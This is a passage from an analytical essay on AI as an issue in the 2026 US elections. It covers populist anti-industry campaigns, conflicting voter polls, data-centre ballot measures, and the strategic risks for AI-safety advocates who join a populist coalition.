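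Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against politicians with ties to the AI industry. Gage credits them with 11 wins out of 11, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted, so only ten politicians lost. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, though many other things could have decided a single race. Gage herself warns that the effects of campaign money and the national swing are hard to separate.

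Two polls that seem to conflict about how much AI mattered to voters can both be accurate, because their questions differed. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A voter can name many major factors but only one most important issue. The exit-poll question also mentioned AI, so people who hadn't thought about it in the voting booth could still say that it mattered.

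Campaigns thought that talking about AI would help them. According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races. Hashim and colleagues found that AI was useful mostly as part of broader complaints about corruption, job losses and electricity bills, although one ad in Montana featured a safety researcher warning about extinction. In late 2024, by contrast, Battiston and colleagues were still trying to explain why politicians were silent about AI.

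The result also weakens an objection from the technology industry's allies. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* describes a report for the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition, which argued that hostility to technology companies had cost Democrats working-class votes. That hostility at least didn't prevent a very large Democratic victory in 2026.

Data centres provide better evidence than the candidates, because voters could oppose them directly. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and voters went against the industry in 40. Opponents didn't need to agree about extinction risk or trust the federal government. However, such votes usually happen where residents have already organised against a project, and the measures mostly concern where companies build rather than what they build. Blocking one data centre may only move it to another county,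 but refusals in enough places could slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

The elections may still help safety policy even if safety money didn't decide them. Politicians respond to what they think wins votes, and Hashim expects them to be less afraid of the industry's money. He predicts a law requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and thinks strict liability is now possible. With the 56 Senate seats he projected, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and they would also need Trump's signature. A campaign that treated every Republican as an agent of the AI companies would make those votes and that signature harder to get.

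### Objections to anti-elite campaigns

Attacks on elites could damage trust in the regulators that safety policy needs. If a campaign tells people that the powerful are corrupt, they may conclude that a new AI department is corrupt too. Support for a slowdown depends partly on believing that governments can regulate AI, so a campaign that convinced people regulation never works would lose some of their support.

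Campaigners can reply that they are attacking companies, and that demanding strong rules shows some confidence in government. They can also point to conduct they want regulators to stop, instead of describing regulators as part of the problem. Whether listeners distinguish between companies and regulators is unknown. A researcher could test this by showing some people an attack on AI companies and comparing their confidence in a proposed safety agency with that of people who saw no attack.

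A movement against elites could also turn on safety advocates. Many of them work at AI companies or well-funded institutes, and Thiel already portrays them as helping a future tyrant. On the left, Transformer reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

The money makes the charge more plausible. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, and Gage puts the total at $40 million by November. Groups classed as pro-safety spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million for the industry's AI groups, so they can't easily present themselves as poor outsiders. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would be awkward for its allies if voters included Anthropic's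 donations in that.

Advocates could refuse money from AI companies, but they would then have far less to spend. They would lose less by letting people with a different reputation make the argument. A reader replying to Transformer's article argued that people believe Sanders about extinction because nobody suspects him of advertising for the technology industry. The same reader thought safety advocates should earn trust by supporting the populist left on matters such as electricity bills. That would probably help with the left, but it could lose them some of the Republican votes they need.

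The most serious objection is that populist rules may do little for safety. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and keep electricity prices down. Hashim criticised the bill for not defining "safe" or discussing how to reach an international treaty. He noted that it used export controls to try to stop AI development from moving abroad, but called this a stopgap at best.

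Hashim also described safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition, because environmental and labour groups have more supporters and better lobbyists. If a company offered union jobs and cheap electricity, much of the coalition might accept the deal and stop campaigning, leaving the people worried about extinction on their own.

He answers his own objection by saying that the alternatives may be even less likely to succeed, so safety advocates may get a hearing only as part of a populist movement. That is a reasonable argument for joining one, but it makes the details of each bill more important. Advocates can ask whether a proposed law would change what a developer does before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Mandatory testing would, and strict liability backed by compulsory insurance might. A higher electricity tariff almost certainly wouldn't, so it makes sense for advocates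 to support one only if their partners support something stronger in return.
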